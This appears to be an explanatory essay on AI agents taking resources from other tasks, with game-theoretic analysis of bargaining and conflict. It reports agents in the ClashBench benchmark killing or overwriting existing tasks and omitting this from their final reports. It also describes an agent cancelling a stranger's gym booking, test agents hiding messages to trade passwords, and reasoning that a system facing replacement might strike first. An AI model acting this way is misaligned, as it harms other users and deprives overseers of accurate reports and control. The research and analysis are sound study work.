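In the informal test by snats, one agent took 1,750 units from the allowance of another agent that was relying on them. This differs from racing for a common pool, where agents take what nobody has yet. Computer scientists call taking a resource from a task that already holds it *preemption*.

### Five ways to leave others short

The table compares preemption with four other acts that can leave rivals without what they need. In the examples, agents A, B and C each have a ten-hour job to run on a shared machine with 20 hours left.

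| Act | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | Asks for more free capacity than it needs | A books fourteen hours for its job |
| Preemption | Takes capacity from a task that holds it | A stops B's running job and starts its own |
| Blocking | Keeps capacity from others without using it | A finishes but leaves the machine locked |
| Sabotage | Damages a rival's work or standing | A corrupts B's data, so B drops out |
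| Monopolising | Secures capacity again and again, so that others never get any | A and B take both places every night |

Overclaiming affects others only by creating a shortage, and a limit on requests is enough to stop it. Sabotage may not give the agent anything its rival held. For example, when Ye and Steinhardt's agents filed false reports in the market for chatbots, they gained by having one fewer competitor. Blocking is hard to tell from ordinary use because an agent that keeps a lock may need it again soon.

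Monopolising is visible only over time. If a fair draw left out one of three agents each night, the same agent would lose all six nights in about one of every 243 six-night runs. A longer losing streak suggests that a rule or pact is responsible.

### When taking is wrong

Preemption is often harmless. An operating system preempts programs many times a second, pausing one to let another run. The machine's owner chose that arrangement, and the paused program later continues from where it stopped.

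Whether an agent does wrong by taking a resource depends partly on who owns it, or at least has a claim to it. Somebody who left a program running by mistake has a weak claim to the memory it occupies. It can be hard to tell who owns what on a shared computer, because jobs for different people may run under the same account.

An agent may be technically able to stop every job on a machine without having the authority to do so. Permission can come from the holder or from whoever runs the resource, but not from the agent's own principal unless the principal is one of these.

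The harm depends on how much work the holder loses. Suppose B's job starts first, and after five hours C stops it to run its own job. C finishes at hour 15, and the five remaining hours are too few to run A's job or restart B's. Only one job finishes, although the machine had time for two. If B had saved its progress, it could resume at hour 15 and finish at hour 20, so two jobs would finish despite the interruption.

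*Concealment* makes the harm harder to repair. If B's principal hears immediately that the job has stopped, they may have time to find another machine. An agent that hides what it did also prevents its own principal from objecting, apologising or changing the agent's instructions.

### How ClashBench creates a conflict

*ClashBench* measures how often language-model agents given a new task take resources that a task already under way holds. In one example, an agent has just finished downloading a large dataset when a second agent, asked to install some software, finds the disk full. The second agent empties the downloads folder, and the first has to download everything again.

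The researchers checked that the existing task was the obstacle. The new task had to succeed when the resource was free, fail or run too slowly while the existing task held it, and succeed again, unchanged, after the existing task released it. The existing task also had to be doing measurable work. GPT-5.6 Sol built the cases and had up to five rounds to repair any that failed these checks.

This procedure excludes tasks that would have failed anyway. It doesn't establish a strict conflict, because both tasks might succeed if an agent could wait for the resource. The benchmark's 20 everyday cases, which involve things like meeting rooms, a family car and loyalty miles, are stricter because each is zero-sum by design. The other 248 cases involve computer resources, and the full set covers 55 types of resource.

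*ClashBench* tested 17 models in three *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. The harnesses were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. Not every model ran in all three, so there were 30 combinations. The agent had enough privileges to stop the existing task and did not need approval for each action. According to the paper, an ideal agent would first look for a way to finish its own task without affecting the existing one. If it found none, it would explain the problem and let the user decide.

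### How often agents took the resource

In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the existing task failed. Based on a language model's reading of the full record of each run, the agent deliberately interfered with the existing task, successfully or not, in 57.1% of runs. Both rates depended heavily on how the existing task held the resource.

| What stands in the way | Example | Deliberate interference | New task succeeded, existing task failed |
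|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state that the agent can overwrite without an error | Settings file | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| A lock or reservation | Database lock | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| A name or place that only one task can have | Meeting room | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| A quota with too little left | Disk space | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Heavy use that slows the new task | Processor time | 27.3% | 13.9% |

For locks and reservations, takeovers were slightly more common than deliberate interference. The two rates can differ because an agent that takes over a lock or reservation can break the existing task without meaning to.

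At least one agent took over the resource in 203 of the 268 cases, and the takeover rate in the median case was 48.7%, so a few unusual cases don't account for the overall rate. The rate was lower in the 20 everyday cases, at 26.9%, but takeovers still occurred in 16 of them.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest takeover rate, 25.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max had the highest, 61.2%, both in Claude Code. The GPT models ran only in Codex, and their rates ranged from 34.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 53.8% for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 5 ran only in Claude Code, so differences between it and the GPT models may come from the harness as well as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in all three harnesses, and its rate varied from 45.5% to 54.7%.

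A low takeover rate can also reflect limited ability, because a run counts as a takeover only if the agent completes its own task. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate in OpenCode, 32.1%, but it interfered in 57.1% of runs, the same as the average for all combinations. Sonnet 5 seems to have been more restrained, since its interference rate of 31.6% was also the lowest.

Competence also helps explain a trend in the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai. In Claude Code, the takeover rate rose from 33.0% for GLM-4.7 to 38.3% for GLM-5.2 and 47.3% for GLM-5.3. The interference rate fell from 52.5% to 44.0% and then rose to 56.6%. GLM-5.3 was only a little more likely to interfere than GLM-4.7, but much more likely to end up with its own task finished and the other one broken.

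### Interference by agents that had noticed the conflict

The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They interfered in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the others. An agent usually has to find out what is holding a resource before it can act, so recognition and deliberate interference tend to occur together, and the difference doesn't show that noticing a conflict makes an agent more aggressive. But ignorance of the conflict can't be the main explanation for interference, because the agent had recognised the conflict in 77.7% of the runs where it interfered.

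When an agent reported a conflict, it interfered before the user had made a decision in 65.6% of runs, and it stopped and left the decision to the user in only 19.4%.

Some agents described their actions as routine. One found that another process held a lock on a code repository, wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", and deleted the lock while it was in use. A GLM-5.3 agent paused another task's processes to free the processor, called this "less destructive", and resumed them later. *ClashBench* presents these as individual examples and doesn't estimate how common such descriptions were.

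The harness could change an agent's decision. When the same model faced the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, it interfered in one and not the other 17.9% of the time. The average interference rates in the two harnesses differed by only 1.5 percentage points. In one case, an agent in Claude Code refused to stop the existing task without permission, but the same model in OpenCode stopped it. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because most cases had only one run per combination.

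### The effect of instructions

In another condition, the researchers told agents that they were in a shared environment and asked them to avoid affecting existing work. This reduced interference by 6.9 percentage points and takeovers by 5.9 points, but agents still interfered in about half of the runs and took over the resource in 38.2%. They recognised conflicts about as often as they did without the instruction, so it mainly affected what they did after recognising one.

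The instruction's wording may partly explain its weak effect. The instruction was to avoid harming other tasks "while completing the user's request", and it didn't cover cases where agents couldn't do both. An instruction to stop and ask in those cases might work better, but the experiment didn't include one.

A third group of agents had permission to stop local processes if necessary. Their interference rate was 7.7 points higher than with no instruction, and their takeover rate was 6.1 points higher. The researchers counted authorised and unauthorised acts alike, so the increase isn't evidence of worse conduct. This group's prompt also described the environment as isolated, whereas the protective prompt described it as shared, so the difference between these two groups reflects what the agents believed about their surroundings as well as what they were allowed to do.

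### Takeovers that agents didn't mention

In 31.9% of the runs where the agent deliberately interfered and the takeover succeeded, the agent reported success in its final message without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it. One GPT-5.5 agent, asked to start a training job, shut down a model that was running on the only available GPU and reported only that training was under way. A Qwen3.8-Max agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get its room for a client meeting, then told the user that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

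*ClashBench* labels this "deceptive concealment", but an omission doesn't prove intent to deceive. If agents were trying to hide misconduct, they should omit it more often when told to protect existing work than when permitted to stop it. The rates were 32.8% and 31.2%, a very small difference in that direction. The omissions may therefore come mostly from a habit of summarizing only the requested task. Either way, the user isn't informed, and the owner of the other task may never learn why it failed.

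The standard for disclosure was also lenient. Any mention of the conflict or the intervention counted as disclosure, so some of the other 68.1% of messages gave the user only a partial account.

### Limits of the benchmark

*ClashBench* describes itself as a stress test, so the 44.5% is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use. Every case contains a conflict that the agent can resolve by force. Many real systems have schedulers, separate accounts or human approval steps that would prevent some of these takeovers. All the cases run on a single computer, and only ten involve GPUs.

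Qwen3.8-27B, another of the tested models, judged whether interference was deliberate and whether agents disclosed it. When the researchers checked random samples of 50 cases by hand, they agreed with 98% of its interference judgements and all of its disclosure judgements. The takeover rate doesn't depend on these judgements, because fixed programs checked whether each task had succeeded. The newest models in the benchmark date from August 2026, and the upward trend among the GLM models is a reason not to assume that later models are safer.

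### Buying priority

Huang and colleagues, who designed the overloaded server described earlier, also tested whether agents would monopolise a queue. Several agents competed for a limited supply of cheap GPU hours, and those that missed out might have to accept slower service or pay more than they could afford. Agents could pay a fee for a guarantee that changed the order of the queue. The researchers varied the fee to see how it affected the agents' behaviour and how often a few of them took the cheap hours.

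Researchers found that two agents could tacitly speed each other's jobs through the queue while delaying the rest, which led to lasting inequality of access. They report that in this and similar settings, warnings and instructions to behave fairly were often not enough when the rules still rewarded exploitation.

Two agents acting independently can also end up shutting out a third. Suppose three agents want two cheap places, each of which would save an agent $60. A lottery assigns the places unless an agent buys a guarantee, and at most two guarantees are for sale. Each agent starts with a two-thirds chance, so the first guarantee is worth $20 to its buyer. The other two agents then each have a half chance at the remaining place, so a guarantee is worth $30 to either of them.

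If the fee is $25, two outcomes are stable. In the first, nobody buys a guarantee, because the first buyer would lose $5. In the second, two agents buy guarantees and the third gets no cheap place. This is stable because either buyer would lose by giving up their guarantee. Two agents get cheap places in both outcomes, so the guarantees save the group nothing, while the buyers pay $50 between them. Only the first outcome would be stable if the fee were above $30, and only the second if it were below $20.

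Seeing the same two agents win every time therefore doesn't show that they have an agreement. But Huang and colleagues also report an agent helping to move another's job forward, which is harder to explain this way.

### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported a case involving a real booking system. Sharma's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) summarizes the case in detail. Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian AI company, asked an agent to book him into a popular gym class. The agent was OpenClaw, a personal assistant program running Anthropic's model Claude. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed.

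Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether it could move him up. The agent tested whether it could cancel other people's places by cancelling that of the first person on the list. It worked, and Bird moved up to third. The agent told him what it had done. When he told it to reverse the change, it replied that it couldn't put the other person back.

The incident was already several months old. Reed (2026), in *Andrew Bird's OpenClaw Booking Hack Reached No. 1 Waitlist Spot*, dates Bird's blog post about it, since deleted, to 10 April. According to Tidy's BBC report, *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* (2026), Bird wrote in the post that the agent's tone had made the experience "more surreal". He considered the agent helpful and not malicious.

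The place belonged to somebody else, and Bird had no authority to give it away. He had only asked whether a move was possible. A stranger lost the first place on the list so that Bird could move up by one, and Bird still had no place in the class. The people in second and third place also moved up by one. But the agent didn't conceal what it had done, so Bird could object at once. He then had it draft an email reporting the flaw to the software's support team.

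The day after the report, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, linked the incident to *specification gaming*, in which an agent technically achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user meant (ASD, 2026). This describes the early bookings well, but is less apt for the cancellation, which came from the agent testing the flaw on a real person and left Bird two places short of the top. The agent could have reported that a cancellation might be possible without attempting one.

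Most of what is known about the incident comes from Bird and from messages that ABC News quoted, but other researchers have since reproduced the behaviour. The security company Aikido built an imitation of the booking system with similar flaws and gave it to OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6, the model Bird had used. According to ClawBeat's summary, *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026), the agent got around the limit on early bookings in nine of ten runs. In two runs it went on to cancel another member's confirmed booking, and in one of those its written record expressed regret. The sample is small, so the rates are uncertain, but the agent broke the gym's rule much more often than it took a booking from another member.

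### Finishing a task or seeking power?

Agents can learn to attack rivals even when the attack itself brings no reward. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind showed this with Gathering, a two-player game in which agents got points only for collecting apples. Each player could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other player for a while. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce than when they were plentiful, because removing the other player left more apples for them. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more.

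The agents in *ClashBench* and at the gym had a much more direct reason to interfere. Each was trying to finish a task, and another user was in the way. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the general pattern: people set the objective and agents improvise the means. *ClashBench* likewise doesn't treat the interference it observed as evidence of a persistent objective to gain power or deceive. Its agents had one task per run, and its two main measures don't record whether they took more than they needed or kept what they took afterwards.

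The differences between types of resource give some support to this explanation. Agents interfered least when the existing task only slowed them down. An agent that wanted processor time for its own sake would still have had a reason to take it, but one that only wanted to finish its own task could often carry on. However, agents may also have interfered less because a slow computer is harder to notice than an error message.

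But an agent can be dangerous without a lasting drive for power. Omohundro's argument concerned resources as a means to other goals, and the benchmark largely fits its premises: the agent needs a resource, gives little weight to the holder's interests, and can take the resource while losing little itself. These agents may have stopped at one resource because their tasks were short. An agent with an open-ended task, such as maximising a company's sales, might always have a use for more and could have a reason to keep what it took.

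Axios also reports a longer case, which OpenAI revealed in August 2026. Agents in OpenAI's testing systems had spent weeks exploiting the company's infrastructure. They had found a way to leave messages for later agents and used it to exchange passwords and methods of attack. Researchers accidentally erased the messages while dealing with a server failure, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. Such a channel is useful for many tasks, so the behaviour is closer to what the argument about instrumental goals predicts. But it doesn't show that the agents valued the channel for itself, since each may have used it only because it helped with the test at hand.

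An experiment could help show whether agents take resources only for their current task or accumulate them for possible future use. It would let agents take more than their task requires, without penalty, and record whether they do and whether they return the surplus when they finish. If agents take only what they need, giving them an easy alternative, such as another room or a way to request more time, should prevent many takeovers. Agents that accumulate resources would have a reason to keep taking them even with such alternatives. Separate accounts and enforced quotas can protect against both kinds of agent because they limit what an agent can take.

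## Why agents may fight over what they could divide

An agent that takes a resource by force often meets resistance. The holder restarts its job, changes the access keys or alerts its principal, and each response uses time and computing power that could have gone into useful work. If both sides can foresee these losses, they should be able to find a division that leaves each better off than a fight would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is why it recurs even though it is so destructive. A side's expected gain from fighting does not solve the puzzle, because a deal that avoided the losses could give both sides more.

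The puzzle of why agents fight over what they could divide applies to software agents too. A "fight" here means any wasteful struggle for the whole of a prize, such as two programs repeatedly shutting each other down, or a lawsuit between their principals.

### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B both claim 100 hours on a machine. Unlike the ten-hour jobs in earlier examples, their work can use any number of hours. If they fight, the winner gets all 100 hours, but each side loses the equivalent of 10 hours in the fight. A wins with probability 0.6, so A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 hours from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70 hours, and B the rest, is better for both than fighting.

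Political scientists call this interval the *bargaining range*. If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ, A's share can lie anywhere between

*p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ.

The range of divisions that both agents prefer to a fight is as wide as the fight's total losses, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal. Fearon's argument assumes that the agents can divide the prize finely and that they don't prefer a gamble to its average value. Agents that dislike risk have an even wider range.

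### Nash's bargaining solution

The range contains many possible deals, and the agents still have to choose one. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If A receives *x* hours, the product is

(*x* − 50)(70 − *x*),

which is largest at *x* = 60. Each agent then gets 10 hours more than it could expect from fighting.

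Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto efficient, and agents in identical positions must get identical results. The choice must not change when an agent's utility is measured on a different scale, or when options the agents would not have chosen are removed.

Nash's solution depends on how well each side would do in a fight. If A found a way to fight without using up any resources, its expected result from a fight would rise from 50 to 60, and the solution would give it 65 hours, 5 more than before, without a fight. Self-interested agents therefore have a reason to prepare for fights they expect to avoid.

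In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative to Nash's rule, in which the agents' gains are proportional to the most that each could hope to gain. In the example above this also gives A 60 hours, but the two rules differ when agents value the resource differently. Suppose that both agents get nothing without a deal, A's utility is proportional to its hours, and B's is proportional to the square root of its hours. Nash's rule gives A about 67 hours, and the other rule gives it about 62. If A insists on Nash's rule and B on the other, they demand 67 and 38 hours, or 105 in total. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey led by Lewis Hammond, lists such clashes between individually reasonable solutions as a possible cause of conflict.

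### Private information and bluffing

Fearon's first explanation for fighting is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has a reason to lie about them. Suppose A makes one final demand, which B can accept or answer with a fight. A fight would take 10 hours from A, as before, but A doesn't know whether it would take 10 or 30 from B. B can therefore expect to net 30 hours from fighting in the first case and 10 in the second.

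If A demands 70 hours, B accepts in both cases. If A demands 90, B accepts only if fighting would cost it 30. Suppose A thinks there is a two-thirds chance of this. The higher demand then gives A an average of

⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 50 ≈ 77 hours,

which is better than a certain 70. A demands 90, and one time in three they fight, even though a deal was available that both would have preferred.

B could try to prevent this by announcing that a fight would cost it only 10. But B would want to say the same if the true figure were 30, so A has no reason to believe the announcement. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind, letting B make an announcement first changes neither A's demand nor the risk of a fight.

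Agents may also disagree about who would win. In another of Fearon's examples, two sides are dividing $100, and a fight would cost each $20. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, so no division will satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A software agent that has found a weakness in a rival's defences is in a similar position, since proving the weakness exists would let the rival repair it.

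Private information is a less convincing explanation for long fights. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that the two sides in a civil war usually know each other's strength and determination well after a few years, yet many of these wars continue.

### Promises that an agent would later break

Fearon's second explanation is that an agent may be unable to commit itself to a deal, which can cause a fight even when neither side has secrets.

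Suppose the machine provides 100 hours today and 100 tomorrow, and the winner of a fight gets all the hours that remain. A would have a 30% chance of winning today. Tonight its principal will replace its language model with a stronger one, which will raise its chance to 90%. Each side still loses 10 hours in a fight.

If B fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 hours and A can expect 50. Both would do better if B got 70 hours each day and A got 30, for totals of 140 and 60. But tomorrow A could expect 80 hours from a fight, so it would no longer accept 30, and B can count on at most 20. Even if A gives up all 100 hours today, B ends up with 120, less than the 130 it expects from fighting now, so B fights today.

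B fights now to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger, not to prevent an attack by A tomorrow. Powell shows more generally that fighting becomes unavoidable when the shift in power is larger than the amount that peace would save. In the example, A's value of fighting rises by 30 hours, from 50 to 80, but a peaceful settlement today would save only 20.

A could prevent the fight by giving up some of its future strength. If it accepted a smaller upgrade that gave it a 70% chance of winning tomorrow, it could expect 60 hours from a fight then and could leave B up to 40. With all 100 of today's hours as well, B would get 140, enough to keep it from fighting. A would get 60 hours instead of the 50 it expects from a fight today.

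Agents may fight over a resource they could divide if holding it gives them more bargaining power later. Fearon discusses territory that makes its owner stronger in the next dispute, and computing power could have the same effect if an agent can use it to improve its own abilities. Giving up a few hours of computing time would then weaken the agent in every later negotiation, so it may refuse even a small concession.

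An advantage to attacking first creates a similar problem. Suppose that in the original dispute over 100 hours, A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. A will leave B alone only if the deal gives it at least 70 hours, and B will leave A alone only for at least 50. No division satisfies both conditions. Fearon adds that repeated dealings do not solve this problem if the first strike eliminates the victim, because the victim then cannot retaliate. In the shared fishery, by contrast, the loss of future catches could deter patient agents from overfishing.

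Agents may also fight because guarding their shares would use up more than fighting would. Suppose A and B settle on 60 and 40 hours, but each must spend 15 hours guarding its share. That leaves them with 45 and 25, both less than the 50 and 30 they could expect from a fight that settled the matter for good. Powell argues that states may go to war for this reason, when deterring an attack indefinitely would take more resources than trying to eliminate the threat.

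### Prizes that cannot be divided

The third explanation is that some prizes can't be divided. Suppose A and B both want the last place in a booking system. The place is worth 100 to each of them, and the odds and costs of fighting are the same as in the first example. If they don't fight, one agent must get nothing, and that agent would do better by fighting, which is worth 50 to A and 30 to B.

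A lottery solves this problem if both agents abide by the result. If A gets the place with probability 0.6, the draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Any lottery that gives A a chance between 50% and 70% is better for both than a fight, because a fight is also a lottery, but one that harms both agents. Fearon gives the example of Mafia bosses who drew lots for construction contracts to avoid damaging wars. The winner could also compensate the loser, for instance by paying it 40.

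However, once the draw is over, the loser has nothing and could still expect to gain by fighting. Powell therefore argues that indivisible prizes are really another commitment problem. The agents can easily find a fair lottery, but they need a way to make the loser accept the result. A booking system can do this by assigning the place and blocking later changes. On a shared machine where any agent can stop any job, the loser can simply stop the winner's job.

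Fearon thinks truly indivisible disputes are rare among states, because most disputes involve several issues and allow for payments. Indivisible disputes may be more common among agents, because a principal's instructions can make a divisible resource indivisible, as in the earlier example of ten-hour jobs that were worthless unless finished.

### Contests

So far, the cost of a fight has been fixed. In many contests agents choose how much to spend, and spending more improves their chances. The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model in 1980. Several rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If agent *i* spends *x*ᵢ and all the agents together spend *X*, agent *i* can expect to gain

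*Vx*ᵢ/*X* − *x*ᵢ.

Spending slightly more raises the agent's expected prize at a rate of *V*(*X* − *x*ᵢ)/*X*² per unit. The agent should keep increasing its spending until this rate falls to 1, when an extra unit brings in exactly what it costs. If there are *n* identical agents that each spend *x*, then *X* = *nx*, and the condition becomes

*V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1.

Each agent therefore spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², and together they spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. For a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

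| Rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Each expects to gain | Each would expect from a free lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize trying to win it, and five spend four-fifths. None of them is making a mistake, since each spends the best amount given what the others spend. The waste comes entirely from the incentive to outspend the others, not from scarcity. A free lottery would also produce one winner, and nobody would have to spend anything.

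Contests are even more wasteful when a small lead makes a large difference. If two agents' chances of winning are proportional to the squares of their spending, each spends 50, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth. Races to be first in a queue are often like this, because being slightly faster is enough to win. Less is wasted if the effort produces something useful, as research might. Money paid to a seller is not lost overall, because the seller still has it.

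### Could advanced AI agents avoid fighting?

Advanced AI agents might be better than people or states at avoiding these traps, because one agent could in principle read another's program and check how it would behave. The economist Preston McAfee described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and betrays that player otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one.

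The same idea could help with the machine that A and B share for two days. If B could verify that A's code would still accept 30 hours tomorrow, and that nobody could change the code overnight, B would have no reason to fight today. Agents might also use inspection to reveal private information, for example by letting a trusted program check how much they would lose by fighting.

More radically, two agents could hand over their resources to a jointly designed successor whose objective combines theirs, weighted according to their bargaining positions. Once it was running, neither original agent would be left to break the deal. But they would first have to agree on the weights, verify that the successor matched their agreement, and arrange the handover so that neither could seize everything partway through.

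These tools are still mostly theoretical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early constructions like McAfee's are brittle because they depend on an exact match between programs. Two programs that behave identically but differ in one variable name would betray each other. A language model's behaviour also depends on billions of numerical weights, which cannot be read to predict what it will do the way a ten-line program can.

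Even perfect inspection may not be enough to prevent conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows this with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals. The first principal gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, while the second gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2. Slot 3 gives each a payoff of 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

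Each principal submits a program that can read the other program's code. Suppose each expects the other to submit a flexible program, which requests its preferred slot but yields to a program that never yields. The best response to a flexible program is one that never yields, so both principals submit that kind. The programs read each other's code perfectly but fail to agree on a slot. The agents have no secrets and can make binding commitments, but their commitments are incompatible because each principal misjudged what the other would submit.

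A related danger is a *commitment race*, in which each agent tries to bind itself before the others do. In the dispute over 100 hours, if A makes it impossible for itself to accept less than 69, B does best to take the remaining 31. But B could also gain by committing first to a minimum of 49. If both commit at the same time, neither can back down and they must fight. Hammond and colleagues also warn that agents that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. A ransomware attacker, for example, is more likely to be paid if the victim can be sure that payment will restore the data.

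DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which each principal adds a renegotiation step to its original program. If the original programs would lead to a wasteful outcome, and both renegotiation steps propose the same improvement, the programs adopt it. Otherwise they act as they would have without the step. In the scheduling example, both could propose slot 3 whenever the programs would otherwise choose different slots. Adding the step can't leave either principal worse off, as long as the other doesn't respond by bargaining harder.

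Under certain assumptions about what the principals expect of each other, the paper proves that each is willing to renegotiate at least up to a guaranteed minimum, the worst payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. In the example this minimum is 1. The guarantee prevents the worst result but does not make the outcome efficient, since slot 1 would give the first principal 3 and leave the second no worse off than slot 3 does. The proof also assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that everyone takes part.

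People who expect advanced agents to avoid fighting can reply that the agents will have strong reasons to invent better procedures, because all of them lose from a breakdown. Agents built on the same model might also hold back from aggression because each reasons that the other will probably make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems could help settle disputes by searching for compromises that people have missed, monitoring agreements, or acting as mediators.

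Agents may have to make important decisions before they have reliable ways to inspect and bind each other. An agent also takes a risk if it opens its code to a rival that might use what it learns to attack. Some agents may want a fight, for example because their training rewarded them for outperforming others rather than for doing well. Better bargaining tools would not help, because these agents would not see damage to their rivals as something to avoid. Even an agent that faithfully follows its principal's instructions can make a threat or an irrevocable commitment that the principal would have rejected after more thought.

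Much of this disagreement is about timing. If agents can make commitments that others trust before they control much worth fighting over, many of the problems Fearon describes become easier to solve. If they acquire the resources first, the early period could be dangerous, even if later agents would have settled the same disputes peacefully.

In a chapter of their survey, Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that is not Pareto efficient. A depleted fishery counts as conflict under this definition, but a peaceful draw that leaves one agent with nothing does not. Their examples range from an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can decide later, to AI advice on military decisions. They also describe an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight simulated countries.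 All five models escalated in some way, even when they had peaceful alternatives. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that an agent can escalate without the justification that Fearon's theory requires.

The survey also identifies a trade-off for human oversight. A promise or threat is most credible when nobody can override it, but being able to override it protects people if the agent has made a mistake. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, designed to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead, was an extreme example of this risk.

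### When one agent is much stronger

Most of these arguments concern agents that can seriously harm each other. When one is much stronger, there may be less waste but a worse outcome for the weaker side. In Tullock's contest, suppose B must spend four times as much as A for the same effort. Each then spends 16 to compete for a prize of 100, and A wins 80% of the time. Together they spend 32, compared with 50 for equal rivals, but after spending, A's expected gain is 64 and B's is 4.

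If A is much stronger than B, any deal both sides would accept leaves B almost nothing. Suppose they are competing for 100 units, A would win a fight with probability 0.98, and fighting would make A lose 1 unit and B lose 2, whoever wins. Both sides could then accept any deal that gives A between 97 and 100 units. Under the theory, they can still avoid a fight, but B would get at most 3 units.

The prospect of trade may not protect a weaker agent from a stronger one that can take its resources. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, but this argument assumes that each party keeps its own resources. Suppose B uses 10 units of electricity to make something that A could make with 6. A gains by trading with B if it has to leave B's electricity alone. But if A can take the 10 units without losing anything,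 it can make the same thing and have 4 units left over. Since electricity is useful for almost any goal, A doesn't need to be hostile to B to prefer this option.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, would try to override human authority. It concludes that without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a sufficiently capable AGI with a long enough time horizon will choose confrontation by default.

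The conclusion depends heavily on how much the agent expects to lose in a confrontation. Even a strong agent may be unsure that it would win, or may depend on people to maintain its hardware. Other strong agents might also treat an attack as a warning and join forces against it. Each of these makes seizing resources less attractive and widens the range of deals that the strong agent would accept. Laws that protect property have the same effect if someone can enforce them against the agent.

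Shifting power makes this situation less stable. People who expect an AI system to become much stronger have a reason to restrict it now, while they still can. A system that expects its operators to replace it next month has a reason to act before then, even if it would probably fail. Both sides might prefer an agreement in which the system accepts limits and people leave it some resources, but each would need to believe the other would keep it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument about countries racing to build advanced AI, and suggests that commitment problems are the more serious of Fearon's two main causes of war.

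### Negotiation experiments with language models

Current agents usually reach a deal when they can only talk. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The researchers compared the results with the equilibrium that game theory predicts for rational negotiators with the same information.

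The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and created 95.4% of the possible gains, ignoring delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 at equilibrium. The experiment discounted later agreements, and by that measure the agents lost 21% to 34% of the possible gains to delay, depending on how patient the two sides were assumed to be. Software agents can complete a round in seconds, so the real loss could be much smaller unless the resource is about to expire. Liang and Xu describe the discounting as a stress test.

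The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although that side could have done better by walking away. The rate was 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for the strongest. These losses came from the agents' poor choices, not from scarcity or incentives, and a simple program that checks whether a contract is profitable could prevent them.

Stronger models did not always get a larger share. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model was the least successful seller against other companies' models, keeping 27% of the gains. This qualifies the result of Project Deal, an Anthropic demonstration in which more capable Claude agents got better prices when trading employees' belongings.

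The level of patience stated in the agents' prompts had the largest influence on how they divided the gains, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. A principal can therefore gain by telling its agent to act more patient than the principal really is. This is a version of the bluff in Fearon's theory. It worked well here partly because both agents knew the stated level of patience and had no reason to doubt it. In an open market, every principal could exaggerate its patience, and other agents would learn to discount such claims.

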